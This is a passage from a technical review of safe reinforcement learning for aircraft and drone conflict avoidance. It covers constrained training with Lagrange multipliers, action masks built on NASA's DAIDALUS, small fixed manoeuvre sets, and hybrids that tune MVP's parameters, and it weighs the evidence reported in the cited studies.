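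The extra 100 steps are a large delay, but at 0.0001 points per step they reduce the reward by only 0.01 points. The threshold may cause part of this delay. In empty sky all nine actions are about equally safe, but the system still discards those that fall slightly below the average, even if one of them leads straight to the destination.

The separate safety value also gives an engineer something to inspect. In examples from Wang and colleagues, it was 0.135 with no aircraft nearby and −0.001 with traffic close by. The order is right, but the positive value cannot be, because the safety reward contains only deductions and its true future value can never be above zero. The network can rank situations by danger, but its output does not measure risk. The split also helps an attacker. When Wang and colleagues fed the aircraft slightly falsified observations at the moments when the safety network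 had the strongest preference, falsifying a quarter of the steps caused as many collisions as falsifying all of them.

Because the threshold is an average, the system still allows the less dangerous actions when all nine are dangerous. The method also doesn't tie the threshold to an acceptable rate of losses of separation. A designer who wants to set such a rate, say one loss in 10,000 flights, has to add it to the training as a separate constraint.

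## Training under an explicit separation constraint

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets the highest acceptable rate of separation losses, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the policy within that limit. With hand-set reward weights, the designer picks the penalty and learns how often the policy loses separation only after training it.

### A limit in place of a weight

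Researchers call the formal version a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the mathematical model of the loop between agent and environment.) It keeps two totals apart. The reward covers only efficiency, for example −0.001 points for each second of delay, and J_R is its expected sum. A second signal, the cost, is 1 when a loss of separation begins and 0 at all other times, and J_C is its expected sum. The problem is to

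maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where d is the limit. J_C is then the expected number of losses of separation per flight, so d = 0.01 allows an average of one loss per 100 flights. A regulator can judge that number without knowing anything about reward functions, which is the method's main attraction.

The limit keeps this meaning only if the designer defines the cost carefully. A cost of 1 for every step inside the protected zone limits the time spent there instead of the number of losses of separation. The standard definition, set out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also discounts future costs just as it does future rewards, so a later loss counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and every loss 100 steps into the flight, a policy that just met a limit of 0.01 would lose separation on 2.7 of every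 100 flights.

### How training finds the penalty

The usual way to solve the problem is to fold the limit into a single score, the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ (J_C − d)

The number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with the highest J_R − λ J_C. That is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ points per loss of separation, and the break-even price of risk follows from λ as it did from a hand-set penalty. The difference is that λ changes during training. The program flies a batch of simulated flights, estimates J_C from them, updates λ, and then adjusts the policy using the new λ. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for this kind of training, gives the update as

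λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy does better than the limit. The floor at zero stops the program from rewarding losses of separation.

Suppose the limit is 0.01, α is 50, λ starts at 1 and each batch has 1,000 flights. As before, a 20-second detour loses 0.02 points, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than 0.02 / λ.

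| Batch | Losses of separation | J_C − d | λ before | λ after | Risk reduction that justifies the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +0.020 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 percentage points |
| 2 | 18 | +0.008 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.83 percentage points |
| 3 | 6 | −0.004 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.91 percentage points |

The first batch has three times as many losses of separation as the limit allows, so λ doubles and the policy learns to take detours that it previously avoided. In the third batch, the policy is safer than the limit requires, so λ falls slightly to recover some efficiency.

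If λ settled at 2.2, one loss of separation would weigh as much as 2,200 seconds of delay, or about 37 minutes. If a designer finds that figure far too low, the limit is too loose.

The designer still has to choose the starting value and the step size. OmniSafe's documentation warns that large values lead to low rewards and small ones may lead to violations. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic updating is standard practice, but there is little empirical evidence on how well it works.

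### Why training oscillates

In the second batch, losses had already fallen by 40%, yet λ rose again. The update adds up every past excess over the limit, so the unsafe early batches keep the multiplier high even after a lower value would be enough. λ falls only when the policy flies more safely than the limit requires. By then the policy is overcautious, and as λ falls, it flies less safely until it breaks the limit and the cycle repeats. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, call this delayed constraint correction.

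Control engineers know the pattern from controllers that act only on the sum of past errors. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed the usual remedy and made λ depend also on the present excess and on how fast it is changing. If the program adds 50 times the present excess to λ after each of the three batches above, the values become 3.0, 2.8 and 2.0 instead of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.2. The penalty is higher at first, and it starts to fall one batch earlier. (In real training the batches would differ as well, because the policy would respond to the new values.)

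Zhang and colleagues object that this remedy depends heavily on its settings, which rarely carry over from one task to another. Their method estimates the disturbance that the changing policy causes and corrects for it. It also starts with a loose limit, equal to the policy's initial cost, and gradually tightens it to d. On general benchmark tasks, none of them involving air traffic, it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%.

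A smoother update does not remove every cause of instability. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) traces the instability to the shape of the Lagrangian, which can have several separate peaks. Suppose training can find only two good policies. The fast one delays flights by 10 seconds on average and loses separation on 3% of them, and the slow one delays them by 80 seconds and loses separation on 0.2%. The fast policy scores higher when λ is below 2.5 and the slow one when λ is above it, so no value of λ produces a policy at the 1% limit, and training may jump back and forth between the two.

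A single aircraft could solve this by randomly choosing the fast policy on about 29% of flights. Many aircraft that decide independently can't coordinate such a choice. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) cites a result that the Lagrangian method can in theory reach the best policy within the limit for one agent, but may fall short for several cooperating agents. The lack of coordination is one way to understand this result.

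In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), simulated teams of agents had to reach goals among obstacles while respecting a shared constraint. Ordinary training met the constraint in 3 to 10% of runs, and a Lagrangian version met it in 21 to 33%. With one obstacle, the Lagrangian version reached the goal in 34% of runs, compared with 76% for ordinary training, and it both reached the goal and met the constraint in 7%, compared with 9%. The Lagrangian version resets its multipliers each time it begins updating an agent's network, which gives them little time to build up and may explain part of the shortfall.

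### Adjusting the multiplier after training

Once ordinary Lagrangian training ends, λ has no further role, and the policy keeps the trade-off it learned last. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that keeps λ adjustable. Like Wang and colleagues, they estimate the future goal reward and the future safety reward separately, but they do it for each pair of agents. The agents combine the two estimates only when they choose an action:

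Q = Q_goal + λ Q_safety

In one example, an action has a goal value of 10 and a safety value of −5, while an alternative has 9 and −1. The first has the higher total when λ, the weight on the safety value, is below 0.25, and the second when it is above. An operator could therefore raise λ for a busy period without retraining the network.

Each agent belongs to several pairs, which may require different actions, so the agents exchange messages over several rounds to agree on a joint choice. Aircraft would have to do this by radio, a negotiation that MVP avoids. One network serves all the pairs, but the number of pairs to evaluate still grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft.

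Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method in a simple navigation game, where 3 to 10 agents had to spread out over target positions without colliding. With three agents and λ between 0.05 and 1, the agents covered 70 to 82% of the targets with safety scores of 93 to 99%. When λ was about 5 or higher, the agents moved so erratically to avoid predicted collisions that they caused new ones, so an operator can't assume that a higher λ is always safer. The convergence proofs don't strictly cover the policy in use, because the safety estimates assume that the agents will pursue only their goals from the next step onward.

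### Limits too small to measure

At a limit of 0.01, a batch of 1,000 flights contains about ten losses of separation, enough for a rough estimate of J_C. At a limit of 1 in 100,000, most batches contain no loss, a problem that very large fixed penalties also have, and this makes the multiplier λ erratic. It drops slightly after every batch without a loss, which is 99% of batches for a policy exactly at the limit and 90% for one ten times worse. It jumps after a batch with a loss, because the estimate is then 100 times the limit.

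An estimate of the separation-loss rate that is typically within about a third of the true value needs around ten losses. At one loss per 100,000 flights, that means a million flights per policy update, or a billion for a thousand updates. Averaging over many small batches doesn't solve this, because the policy changes between batches and the older flights came from earlier versions of it. Showing that the finished policy keeps the loss rate below a small limit requires separate test runs.

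A practical compromise is to limit something that happens more often than a loss of separation. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) does this for a drone flying among obstacles. Its cost function includes a collision signal and a margin term that rises from 0 at a chosen safe distance to 1 at contact, so near misses also inform training. For aircraft, a designer could limit passes within 8 miles, which would give far more events per batch than the 5-mile minimum. But the designer would then have to work out how many losses of separation that limit implies.

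### What an average leaves open

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the standard formulation limits the mean cost. A policy can meet a limit of 0.01 if every flight has a 1% risk, or if 2% of flights pass through a busy crossing with a 50% risk each and the rest have none. Training does not favor one over the other.

Experiments in *Sauté RL* (2022) show that the worst cases can be far from the mean. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, ordinary training gave a mean safety cost of 19.9, but the worst 1% of runs had safety costs of 68 or more. The method of Stooke and colleagues lowered the mean to 13.7 but raised the threshold for the worst 1% to 83. The method in *Sauté RL*, which adds the remaining safety allowance to the agent's observations, lowered the mean to 0.2 and the threshold to zero.

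With many aircraft, the limit may also apply to an average over the whole fleet. Kahe and Kebriaei use such a limit and note that it does not apply to any single agent. If 10 of 100 aircraft fly a crossing route with a 10% risk each and the other 90 have no risk, the fleet still meets a 1% limit. A separate multiplier for each aircraft prevents this, though each aircraft's limit still applies to an average over its own simulated flights.

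The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on expected cost from safety conditions that must hold in every state, and includes an exercise on which kind suits collision avoidance and which suits an average delay budget. Collision avoidance needs a condition that holds in every state, and an aircraft can enforce that only by checking each command in flight.

### Constrained training in air traffic

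Most recent work on learned separation still relies on penalties. The *Diffusion-RL* study formally constrains how the aircraft moves and which flight levels it may use, but leaves separation in the reward. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) makes separation the main reward term. There is therefore little direct evidence on constraining separation itself.

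Baneshi, Cerezo Magaña and colleagues (2024), in *Aircraft Trajectory Planning for Climate Hotspot Avoidance Considering Air Traffic Complexity*, use the Lagrangian method in planning aircraft routes to limit flight through climate hotspots, regions where emissions cause unusually strong warming. They reward the planner for lowering traffic complexity, a score that rises when aircraft with different headings, speeds or flight phases share the same block of airspace. Neither the constraint nor the reward measures losses of separation. The planner adjusts the speed and altitude of whole flights in one-hour steps, long before an on-board system would search for conflicts.

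The experiments used about 6,000 real flights over Europe from one afternoon in 2018, split into groups of 90 to 120, with artificial hotspots. Each aircraft had its own multiplier and a limit of zero violations. Over 100 test groups, the constrained policy cut hotspot violations by 84.2% and complexity by 49.9%. A policy trained only to lower complexity cut violations by 33.3% and complexity by 46.9%, while one trained only to avoid hotspots cut violations by 98.1% but raised complexity by 12.3%. The constrained policy was a good compromise, but it did not meet its limit because almost a sixth of the violations remained.

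One reason may be the printed update rule, which changes λ according to how much worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour and leaves out the total cost. Averaged over the policy's own actions, that difference is close to zero however many hotspots the aircraft enter, so the rule would do little to keep λ rising. The code may differ from the printed formula.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constrain separation in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning*. In their simulator, airliners fly at 400 knots and a single altitude around moving thunderstorms, and each can turn by up to 30 degrees every 12 seconds. The constraint sets a limit of 0.01 on the combined rate of coming within 5 miles of another aircraft or too close to a storm. In 20,000 training runs, this rate fell to about the limit after the first 4,000 but occasionally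 exceeded it again after 14,000.

In 100 test runs each with four, six and eight aircraft, this policy had no losses of separation between aircraft. It came too close to storms in 1%, 2% and 5% of cases respectively, so the rate with eight aircraft was five times the combined limit. The tests don't establish that losses between aircraft are within the limit either, because zero losses in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, three times the limit.

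The study also can't show how much the constraint contributed. The reward still deducts 10 points for a loss of separation, so the full penalty is 10 + λ. Pang and colleagues report neither the values of λ nor a rule for updating it, and they did not train the same policy without the constraint for comparison.

Pang and colleagues write that the constraint "does not guarantee safe actions during execution", so they added a second network that replaces unsafe turns before the aircraft flies them. With it, the combined violation rate fell below 1% after about 3,000 training runs and stayed there. They also tested this system with random errors in the aircraft's movement. At the highest level, where the typical error was as large as the distance flown in each 12-second step, losses of separation between aircraft rose from 1.0% to 7.5% and violations of the storm margin from zero to 17.5%. Losses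 between aircraft alone were above 1% at nine of the eleven error levels tested, including the smallest error they added.

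## Limiting the manoeuvres the policy may choose

Reward weights and constraints make unsafe commands rarer, but the policy can still give them. An action mask is a rule that removes the unsafe options at each decision, before the policy chooses. Wang and colleagues use a simple mask that discards actions with a below-average safety value, but that value is a learned estimate. If the mask is instead calculated from positions and velocities, an engineer can check it in the same way as MVP.

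### How an action mask works

A policy with a fixed list of options gives each option a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if a drone can turn left, fly straight on or turn right, and the network gives these options scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, their probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19% (rounded, so they add up to 101%).

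If a left turn would cause a loss of separation, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number before the softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses minus 100 million. The probability of a left turn drops to almost zero, and the other two options rise to 62% and 38%. The ratio between them stays the same, so the mask does not change which safe option is more likely.

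Training can also use the masked probabilities. If the drone flies straight on and earns a reward, the update raises the score for flying straight, lowers the score for turning right and doesn't change the score for turning left. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is a valid update for the masked policy. But the network learns nothing about the masked left turn, which still has the highest score and so becomes the most likely command if the mask ever fails.

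Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a simple strategy game, where a program selects one of its units and sends it to gather resources. On the largest map, only about 2 of the 576 squares held a unit worth selecting. With the invalid squares masked, the policy scored 40 points on all four map sizes. With a penalty for invalid choices instead, it matched that score only on the smallest map, at one of the four penalty settings. On the larger maps it never averaged more than 1 point, and Huang and Ontañón report that it struggled to find even its first reward. Masking will probably speed up training less in air traffic, because most commands to an aircraft are safe most of the time.

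Switching the mask off after training lowered the score to between 17 and 34 points. An aircraft could have the same problem if its mask leaves out an intruder, for example because a position report is missing.

When a policy outputs a number, such as a turn angle, rather than choosing from a list, the designer can rescale the output to fit the safe range. If only right turns of 6 to 30 degrees are safe, an output of −1 becomes 6 degrees, 0 becomes 18 and 1 becomes 30. This is harder when the safe range has two separate parts, one on each side of the intruder, because the system must first choose a side.

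### Deciding which options are unsafe

A mask for aircraft on the ground can rely on known facts, while a mask for aircraft in the air has to predict where they will all be by the time a manoeuvre takes effect. In *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations* (2026), taxiing aircraft go forward, stop, turn left or turn right on a grid. The mask removes moves that the taxiway layout, the aircraft's heading, other aircraft on the grid or the runway rules forbid.

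DAIDALUS, a free software library from NASA, makes such predictions for drones. It calculates which tracks (directions of flight over the ground), ground speeds, vertical speeds and altitudes would keep the drone separated from all nearby traffic. NASA's researchers have formally verified the core algorithms, meaning they used a computer-based proof system to prove that the algorithms meet their mathematical specification.

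The earlier example of two drones illustrates such a calculation. They are 600 metres apart, closing nearly head-on at 20 metres per second, and would pass 20 metres apart with 50-metre protected zones. Suppose that each would pass on the other's left, and one can choose from seven turns while the other flies straight on.

| Turn | Distance at the closest point of approach | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 15° left | 58 m | keeps it |
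| 10° left | 32 m | removes it |
| 5° left | 6 m | removes it |
| None | 20 m | removes it |
| 5° right | 46 m | removes it |
| 10° right | 72 m | keeps it |
| 15° right | 98 m | keeps it |

The result depends on the look-ahead time. DAIDALUS accepts a manoeuvre that is free of conflict within that time, even if it leads to a conflict later. In the example, none of the seven options would bring the drones within 50 metres of each other in less than 27.5 seconds. With a look-ahead time of 25 seconds, the mask would therefore keep them all, including flying straight on.

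The calculation also assumes that the other aircraft will not manoeuvre, which can cause a new conflict when both drones use the same mask. Each has the other on its left, so both have the same three safe turns. If one turns 15 degrees left and the other 10 degrees right, they move towards the same side and pass about 6 metres apart, although each turn was safe on its own. The next check would detect the new conflict, but the drones would be closer by then and need larger turns. MVP avoids this because it always pushes the two aircraft in opposite directions. A designer could get the same coordination by keeping only the turns on the nearer side of the conflict, but the policy would have fewer turns to choose from.

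A mask also depends on an assumption about how the aircraft itself will move. DAIDALUS can treat manoeuvres as instantaneous or calculate them with a fixed turn rate. NASA supplies settings for 1.5 and 3 degrees per second, at which a 30-degree turn takes 20 and 10 seconds respectively. A mask that assumes instantaneous turns would keep some options that the aircraft can't complete in time.

Sometimes the mask rules out every manoeuvre. If the program masks options by giving them all the same huge negative score, they all become equally likely, and the drone picks one at random. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) sets the scores of masked options to minus infinity instead. With every option masked, the formula that turns scores into probabilities would then divide zero by zero and give no answer. A designer therefore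 has to write a separate rule for this case.

When DAIDALUS finds no conflict-free manoeuvre, it looks for one that regains separation in good time. It starts with a preset minimum distance and shrinks it step by step until some manoeuvre can achieve it. With a starting distance of 50 metres and a factor of 0.8, it would try 50 metres, then 40, then 32. If the distance shrinks to the user-set threshold for a near mid-air collision, DAIDALUS reports that no recovery manoeuvre exists. To help avoid this situation, it also calculates the last moment at which each type of manoeuvre would still prevent a loss of separation.

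### Choosing among verified manoeuvres

DAIDALUS began as an aid for remote pilots, who chose among its four types of manoeuvre themselves. NASA's ICAROUS software, which flies drones without a pilot, uses the same calculations but always picks the type its user has set as the default. Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues replaced this default with a small learned policy in *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism for a Formally Verified Sense and Avoid Algorithm*.

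When a conflict arises, the network receives the intruder's relative position and velocity in three dimensions. It has two hidden layers of 20 nodes and outputs the probabilities of changing track, speed, altitude or vertical speed. DAIDALUS then supplies the manoeuvre itself, such as the new track. The network has only 644 parameters, which is very small by current standards.

The policy receives its reward once, at the end of each simulated flight. The reward function multiplies the worst severity of any loss of separation by −2,000 and the largest deviation from the planned path by −1,000, and adds 1,000 points for reaching the destination. Balachandran and colleagues do not give the units of the deviation, so the 2-to-1 ratio is little guide to how the reward trades separation against staying on the path. If severity ran from 0 to 1 and deviation were in metres, a 3-metre detour would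 lose more points than a direct collision.

In the tests, a drone flew east between two points, and one intruder approached so that the two would lose separation if neither reacted. The protected zone was a cylinder 20 metres in radius and 5 metres high. Balachandran and colleagues trained two policies, one for intruders that would come within 15 metres at the planned meeting point and one for the rest.

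The policy for the closer encounters tended to choose speed changes when the intruder crossed the drone's path or flew roughly the same way, since speed changes cause no deviation. When the intruder came nearly head-on, a speed change could not prevent the loss of separation, so the policy tended to change altitude or vertical speed. The other policy tended to choose turns in head-on encounters. If two drones would pass 16 metres apart, a turn has to add only 4 metres, while a climb may have to clear the full 5-metre height of the zone.

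These choices are sensible, but it is unclear whether making them required a neural network. Balachandran and colleagues report neither success rates nor a comparison with the ICAROUS default. With one intruder, a program could calculate all four manoeuvres and pick the one with the smallest deviation, without any training.

Balachandran and colleagues argue that safety is preserved because the network chooses only among formally verified manoeuvres. This holds for a single manoeuvre if the drone can carry it out, its measurements are accurate and the intruder flies straight on. But in the head-on tests, the policy learned to avoid speed changes because they led to losses of separation, so the system must have let it choose a type of manoeuvre that could not resolve the conflict. Training made this choice less likely but did not rule it out. An action mask could rule it out, because DAIDALUS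 can report when a type of manoeuvre has no conflict-free value left.

A series of safe choices can also fail if the policy keeps switching between them. Balachandran and colleagues warn that an optimising selection method may introduce "non-deterministic behaviors such as non-convergence", and that engineers need to understand its effects before using it in a safety-critical system. Suppose the drone starts to climb, but two seconds later the network selects a turn, and two seconds after that it selects the climb again. Either manoeuvre would have resolved the conflict if the drone had completed it. While the drone switches between them, the intruder gets closer and the necessary manoeuvre grows, just as MVP's command in the drone example grew from 1 to 3 metres per second when the warning came 20 seconds later.

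DAIDALUS cannot by itself prevent the policy from switching between manoeuvres during a conflict, because in its basic form it calculates its guidance only from current positions and velocities. The simplest remedy is to hold each chosen manoeuvre until the conflict is over, unless it stops being safe. Balachandran and colleagues recorded one choice per encounter in training, so their experiments did not test switching. They also tested only one intruder at a time. With several intruders, the choice of manoeuvre type matters more, because a turn that suits one conflict may take up airspace needed to resolve another.

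### Filtering headings among thunderstorms

Pang and colleagues, whose constrained policy steers airliners around thunderstorms, use a mask to correct the policy's turns. The policy first picks a turn and a second network then adjusts it, so the system works more like a safety filter than a mask in the strict sense. The mask is a fixed rule that divides the compass into 12 sectors of 30 degrees and checks 30 nautical miles along each, about four and a half minutes of flight at 400 knots. A sector gets 0 if flying that way would lead to a loss of separation from an aircraft or a storm, 1 if it is safe and leads towards the exit, and 0.5 if it is safe but leads elsewhere.

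The second network has three parts, called heads. One moves an unsafe heading to the nearest safe one, another keeps a safe heading unchanged if it leads towards the exit, and the third penalises safe headings that lead elsewhere. Pang and colleagues trained this network in advance on random commands, using the rule's values as labels, and kept it fixed while the policy learned.

A network approximates the safety rule so that the policy can learn from the correction. Training requires information about how a small change in the chosen heading would change the heading the aircraft flies, and a hard rule that switches abruptly between safe and unsafe doesn't provide it. Engineers can check the rule itself, but because the network only approximates it, nothing guarantees that the network always applies it correctly.

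The sectors are also coarse. At 30 miles, the centres of two neighbouring sectors are about 16 miles apart, so one sector can contain both safe and unsafe headings. The rule then either forbids some safe headings or allows some unsafe ones. Pang and colleagues do not explain what happens if every heading within the 30-degree turn limit is unsafe.

They report safe separation in over 99% of cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method, a planner that searches for collision-free paths without learning. The 82% is how often the planner reached the exit with eight aircraft, and it lost separation between aircraft in 17% of cases. Comparing the policy with and without the filter gives a better measure of the filter's contribution. Without the filter, the policy had no losses of separation between aircraft and reached the exit in 95% of cases. The filter raised that to 99% and cut violations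 of the storm margin from 5% to 1%. With 100 runs per setting, chance could explain part of this difference.

Pang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the three heads. The version that only moved unsafe headings learned fastest, in about 1,000 training runs compared with about 4,000 for the other two. The version that only penalised safe headings that pointed away from the exit violated the storm margin in 8% of cases, more than the unfiltered policy did in any of the main tests. A penalty that pushes aircraft towards the exit can push them towards a storm in the way, and this version had nothing to correct that.

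The extra distance flown under the full system is uncertain. Its routes were on average 8% longer than a straight line in the comparison of heads, but 33% longer in the separate tests with position errors, even when the error was zero. Pang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

In further tests with up to 45 aircraft, 99% to 100% reached their exits. But the airspace grew with the traffic, from 200 by 200 miles with 5 aircraft to 600 by 600 miles with 45, so the density was about 1.25 aircraft per 10,000 square miles in both cases. The main test, with eight aircraft in the smallest airspace, had a higher density of 2. The larger tests suggest that the system works over a wide area, but they don't show how it would handle heavier traffic.

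### Small sets of fixed manoeuvres

A designer can also limit the policy from the start by giving it only a few manoeuvres to choose from. According to *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, a controller who can use every standard heading, turn, speed and altitude has over 100 possible instructions for each aircraft, and probably closer to 200. A short list of manoeuvres speeds up training and makes the commands easier to predict.

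One of the shortest lists contains only speed changes. In the work of Brittain and colleagues, airliners can slow down, hold their speed or speed up. This works on routes that cross or merge, because one aircraft can let the other go first, but it doesn't work head-on. If one of the two drones in the example halves its speed, they still pass 20 metres apart, but ten seconds later. A mask would remove all three options, so shortening the list makes it more likely that the mask will leave no manoeuvre to choose.

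Sui, Ma and Wei (2023), in *Tactical Conflict Solver Assisting Air Traffic Controllers Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a longer list of manoeuvres based on instructions controllers already give. An aircraft can change altitude in steps of 300 metres, change speed in steps of 10 knots, or move 6 nautical miles to the side of its route. Combined with different waiting times before the manoeuvre starts, these make 108 options. The policy instructs one aircraft of a conflicting pair and, if that isn't enough, the other.

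A simulator then predicts the next 12 minutes, and the controller sees the proposal only if the two aircraft stay clear of each other and of all their neighbours throughout. Otherwise the controller has to resolve the conflict alone. This is a workable way to handle an empty list, as long as a controller is available and has enough time.

Sui and colleagues tested the policy on 1,000 simulated conflicts near China's busiest waypoint, each predicted about six minutes ahead. The policy resolved 87.1% of them, compared with 46% for random choices from the same list. About 94% of its successful solutions needed only one instruction. In traffic 1.4 times as dense, a retrained policy resolved 81.2%. These figures are slightly inflated, because the program tried both orders of the two aircraft and kept the better result.

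The policy mostly changed altitude and rarely used the other options. Speed changes of 10 knots are too small for such short notice. They shift an aircraft's position by only one nautical mile in six minutes, and the required separation was 10 kilometres (5.4 nautical miles).

It is unclear whether the remaining 12.9% of conflicts had no solution on the list or whether the policy failed to find one. A program could find out by checking every option. Sui and colleagues' method took 1.13 seconds on average to produce and check a solution, so trying all 108 instructions for one aircraft would take about two minutes at that speed. If this search resolved more conflicts than the policy, the policy would be faster but less safe.

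### Building large turns from small ones

Action-stacking keeps the list of manoeuvres short during training but lets the system give larger commands in use. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, a policy controls two airliners and has five options at each step: do nothing, or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right. The penalty for giving an instruction soon after the last one fades over a minute, so the policy does best by giving several instructions in quick succession and then waiting.

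After training, the program merges each burst of commands into one instruction. It queries the policy for a command, updates the aircraft's assigned heading and queries again without advancing simulated time. It stops when the policy does nothing, turns the aircraft the other way or gives a command to the other aircraft. Seven right turns of 10 degrees become one instruction to turn right 70 degrees. The aircraft then turns earlier than in training, where the same seven commands would take about 40 seconds to give.

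When the policy only had to keep two aircraft on their routes, the penalty cut the average number of instructions from 113 to 14.5 per run, and stacking halved that to 7.2. A second policy, which could choose directly from 37 options with turns of up to 90 degrees, averaged 6.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The short list had a clearer advantage when the policy also had to keep the aircraft apart. After the same amount of training, the stacked policy had one loss of separation in 100 test runs and the policy with 37 options had nine. Stacking loses little flexibility here, since 10-degree steps can add up to any of the larger turns. But both policies could only turn the aircraft, not change their speed or altitude. The comparison also covers just one trained policy of each kind and does not include a geometric method such as MVP, which needs no training for a conflict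 between two aircraft.

Avoiding the other aircraft also took far more instructions. The stacked policy averaged 81 per run, about one every 22 seconds over half an hour, and the policy with 37 options averaged 126. A controller could hardly give that many to two aircraft by radio while also handling others. Nilsson and colleagues let at most one aircraft in the sector turn every 5 seconds, and needed between 17 and 85 instructions per run of about 17 minutes with 10 to 20 aircraft. Their simulator was simpler, with instant turns and no fixed routes.

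## Combining a geometric method with a learned policy

In a hybrid, a geometric method and a learned policy both help to produce the manoeuvre. The small network that picks a type of manoeuvre for DAIDALUS to calculate is a modest example, and later hybrids give the learned part more to do. In some, a network sets the geometric method's parameters, such as its look-ahead time. Others add a learned correction to the method's output. Still others use the fixed and learned parts at different levels of planning, for example with a ground scheduler that limits how much traffic the policy has to handle in the air.

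All three keep a fixed part that an engineer can check, but that part protects the aircraft much more in some than in others. One way to judge the protection is to work out what the aircraft would do if the network output nonsense.

### Setting MVP's parameters

MVP normally uses one fixed look-ahead time and one fixed choice of whether aircraft may change heading, speed, altitude or some combination of these. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no single combination of settings suits every conflict. A longer look-ahead time allows earlier and smaller manoeuvres, but it also makes MVP include more distant intruders in its sum, which can weaken the response to the nearest one. They therefore trained a network to choose both settings for each conflict, and MVP then calculates the manoeuvre.

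In the simulations, small drones flew straight routes at one altitude across a square 12 nautical miles wide. The protected zone had a radius of 50 metres and extended 50 feet vertically. The network received the drone's own heading, speed and bearing to its next waypoint. For each of the four nearest aircraft, it also received the current distance, the relative heading, and the time and distance at the closest point of approach. One output set the look-ahead time, from 0 to 600 seconds. The other outputs switched heading and speed changes on or off. In a second version of the system, they also switched altitude changes on or off.

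The reward was −1 when a loss of separation occurred and 0 otherwise. Every drone shared the penalty for every loss in the airspace. This creates the credit assignment problem that Badea and colleagues faced, and Ribeiro and colleagues expected it to lengthen training. They left delay and distance out of the reward because they did not want to decide how many metres of detour one loss of separation is worth.

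Training used 16 traffic scenarios of 20 minutes each, with 576 drones in the air at once, or 40,000 per 10,000 square nautical miles. Without avoidance, a scenario averaged about 600 losses of separation. Training cycled through the scenarios about nine times, for 150 runs in total, and the losses levelled off after roughly 90 runs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the hybrid at 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 drones per 10,000 square nautical miles, with three new half-hour scenarios at each density. The baseline was plain MVP with a look-ahead time of 300 seconds and all manoeuvre types enabled. That look-ahead time was the best single value for the training scenarios, so the baseline was reasonably strong.

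The hybrid had fewer losses of separation than plain MVP at all three densities, including the one 50% above the training density. The remaining losses were slightly more severe on average, probably because the hybrid prevented mostly shallow ones.

The hybrid did worse than the baseline on every other measure. The drones had considerably more conflicts, spent longer resolving them, and flew longer routes that took more time. The comparison of conflicts is fair, because Ribeiro and colleagues counted them with a 300-second look-ahead for both systems. The hybrid usually looked further ahead than the baseline, so the drones manoeuvred more often, and each manoeuvre could cause a secondary conflict. The reward did not discourage this. An operator would want to know how many extra minutes of flight each prevented loss of separation required, but Ribeiro and colleagues plot the two results separately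 and don't calculate this.

### Where the improvement came from

When the network could vary only heading and speed, it used both in 99.7% of its decisions, so in practice it controlled only the look-ahead time. It chose 426 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran plain MVP with this average in place of 300 seconds, and it did no better. The gain must therefore have come from varying the look-ahead time from case to case, not just from lengthening it.

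When altitude changes were allowed, the network changed only heading and speed in about half of its decisions, with an average look-ahead time of 512 seconds. In most of the others it also changed altitude, with a look-ahead time of only 137 seconds. It resolved distant conflicts early without changing altitude and used climbs and descents for urgent ones. This worked well partly because all the traffic started at one altitude, so a drone that climbed entered nearly empty airspace. Drones would not have that escape in airspace with traffic at several altitudes.

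Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons why varying the settings might help. A short look-ahead time lets a drone concentrate on its most urgent conflicts. Giving neighbouring drones different settings also makes them less likely to all move the same way. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how the network decided which drone should do what.

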